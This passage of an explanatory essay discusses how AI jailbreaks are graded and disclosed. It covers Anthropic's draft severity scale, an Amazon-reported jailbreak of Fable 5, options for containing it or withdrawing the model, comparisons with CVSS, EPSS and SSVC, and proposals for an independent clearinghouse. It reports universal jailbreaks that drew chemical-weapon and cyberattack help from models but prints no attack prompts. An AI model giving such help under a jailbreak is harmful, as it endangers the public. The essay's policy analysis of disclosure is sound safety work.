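Judging a jailbreak by what it adds makes sense for the same reason that developers worry about uplift. But it has the same weakness as the uplift model, because if jailbreaks of two models give the same dangerous help, each adds little to the other.

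### Contain or withdraw

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would have been rated CJS-0, because other models could do everything it demonstrated. The assessment would then have stopped before anyone considered breadth, which was the strongest reason to worry. A rating depends on what people know about a jailbreak, and on 12 June they didn't know enough. A cautious assessor could give an untested method the highest plausible level and lower it as results come in, but the draft's rule against lowering a level would need an exception.

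The scale also doesn't determine when a developer should withdraw a model. Anthropic proposes to match its response to a jailbreak's severity. For the worst class, it promises to begin preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, so the response would come too late to prevent the first attack.

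Schwartau's timing rule is a better test. Containing a method is enough if Anthropic can block it before anyone is likely to use it for serious harm. Otherwise, Anthropic has to remove the dangerous ability temporarily, but not necessarily the whole model. Fable 5 already sent nearly all biology questions to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic could have done the same with everything resembling security work while it tested Amazon's method. This would have annoyed many programmers, since ordinary debugging can look like a search for flaws, but they could still have used Fable 5 for the rest of their work.

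Withdrawing the model makes sense if the jailbreak is universal and even a crude block on the whole subject fails to stop it. The case is even stronger if one successful attack could do irreversible harm. The scale accounts for severe consequences and the lack of a fix, but it doesn't separately score whether the damage can be undone.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's draft with three systems from ordinary software security. CVSS scores how severe a flaw is, EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it, and SSVC recommends how urgently an organisation should act. Companies learned over many years that a severity score alone is a poor way to decide what to repair first, because attackers never use most of the flaws with high scores. The draft most resembles CVSS. The government and Anthropic disagreed about severity in June, but they also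 needed something like SSVC to decide what to do.

### Who gives the grade

A company that drafts a severity scale and then grades jailbreaks of its own models has an interest in giving low grades. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, support the CJS scale but object to this arrangement. Developers like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, and a universal jailbreak undermines that claim. Most also keep their grading rules secret, so a flaw that one developer considers extremely serious might hardly interest another.

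Reporting a jailbreak is often difficult. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automatic reply. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction, but participants must sign agreements that forbid them to publish their findings, even after the company has fixed the problem. These agreements may also stop participants from warning another company whose model has the same weakness.

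Anthropic's new channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can use it without signing such an agreement, though it doesn't pay. They can tell other developers what they found, and can publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme for biological weapons is still closed, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened the new channel because of the suspension rather than because hacking is more dangerous.

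They want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them by a common standard, tell every affected developer and the government at once, and publish the results after the problem is fixed. The CERT Coordination Center has done something similar for software security since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to CERT, but it depends on developers choosing to take part.

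A clearinghouse could have helped in June. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and also sells its own AI, gave officials its report by telephone, and the only detailed assessment came from Anthropic, whose model was in question. An independent grader could have tried Amazon's prompts on other models within hours and shown how much capability the examples added beyond what those models already offered. Testing how far the method extended would have taken longer, so officials would still have had to decide whether to impose a short pause before knowing the result.

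The need for a common standard is growing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that researchers found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, although the automated search in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found none for that model. If governments treat each such discovery as a separate emergency, what happens to a developer may depend on who happens to contact whom.

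In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system, modelled on CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by the capability they add, their scope and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria closely match three of the four in Anthropic's draft. With the Forum's backing, several developers are more likely to use the same terms, but the Forum's members are the companies whose models would be graded.
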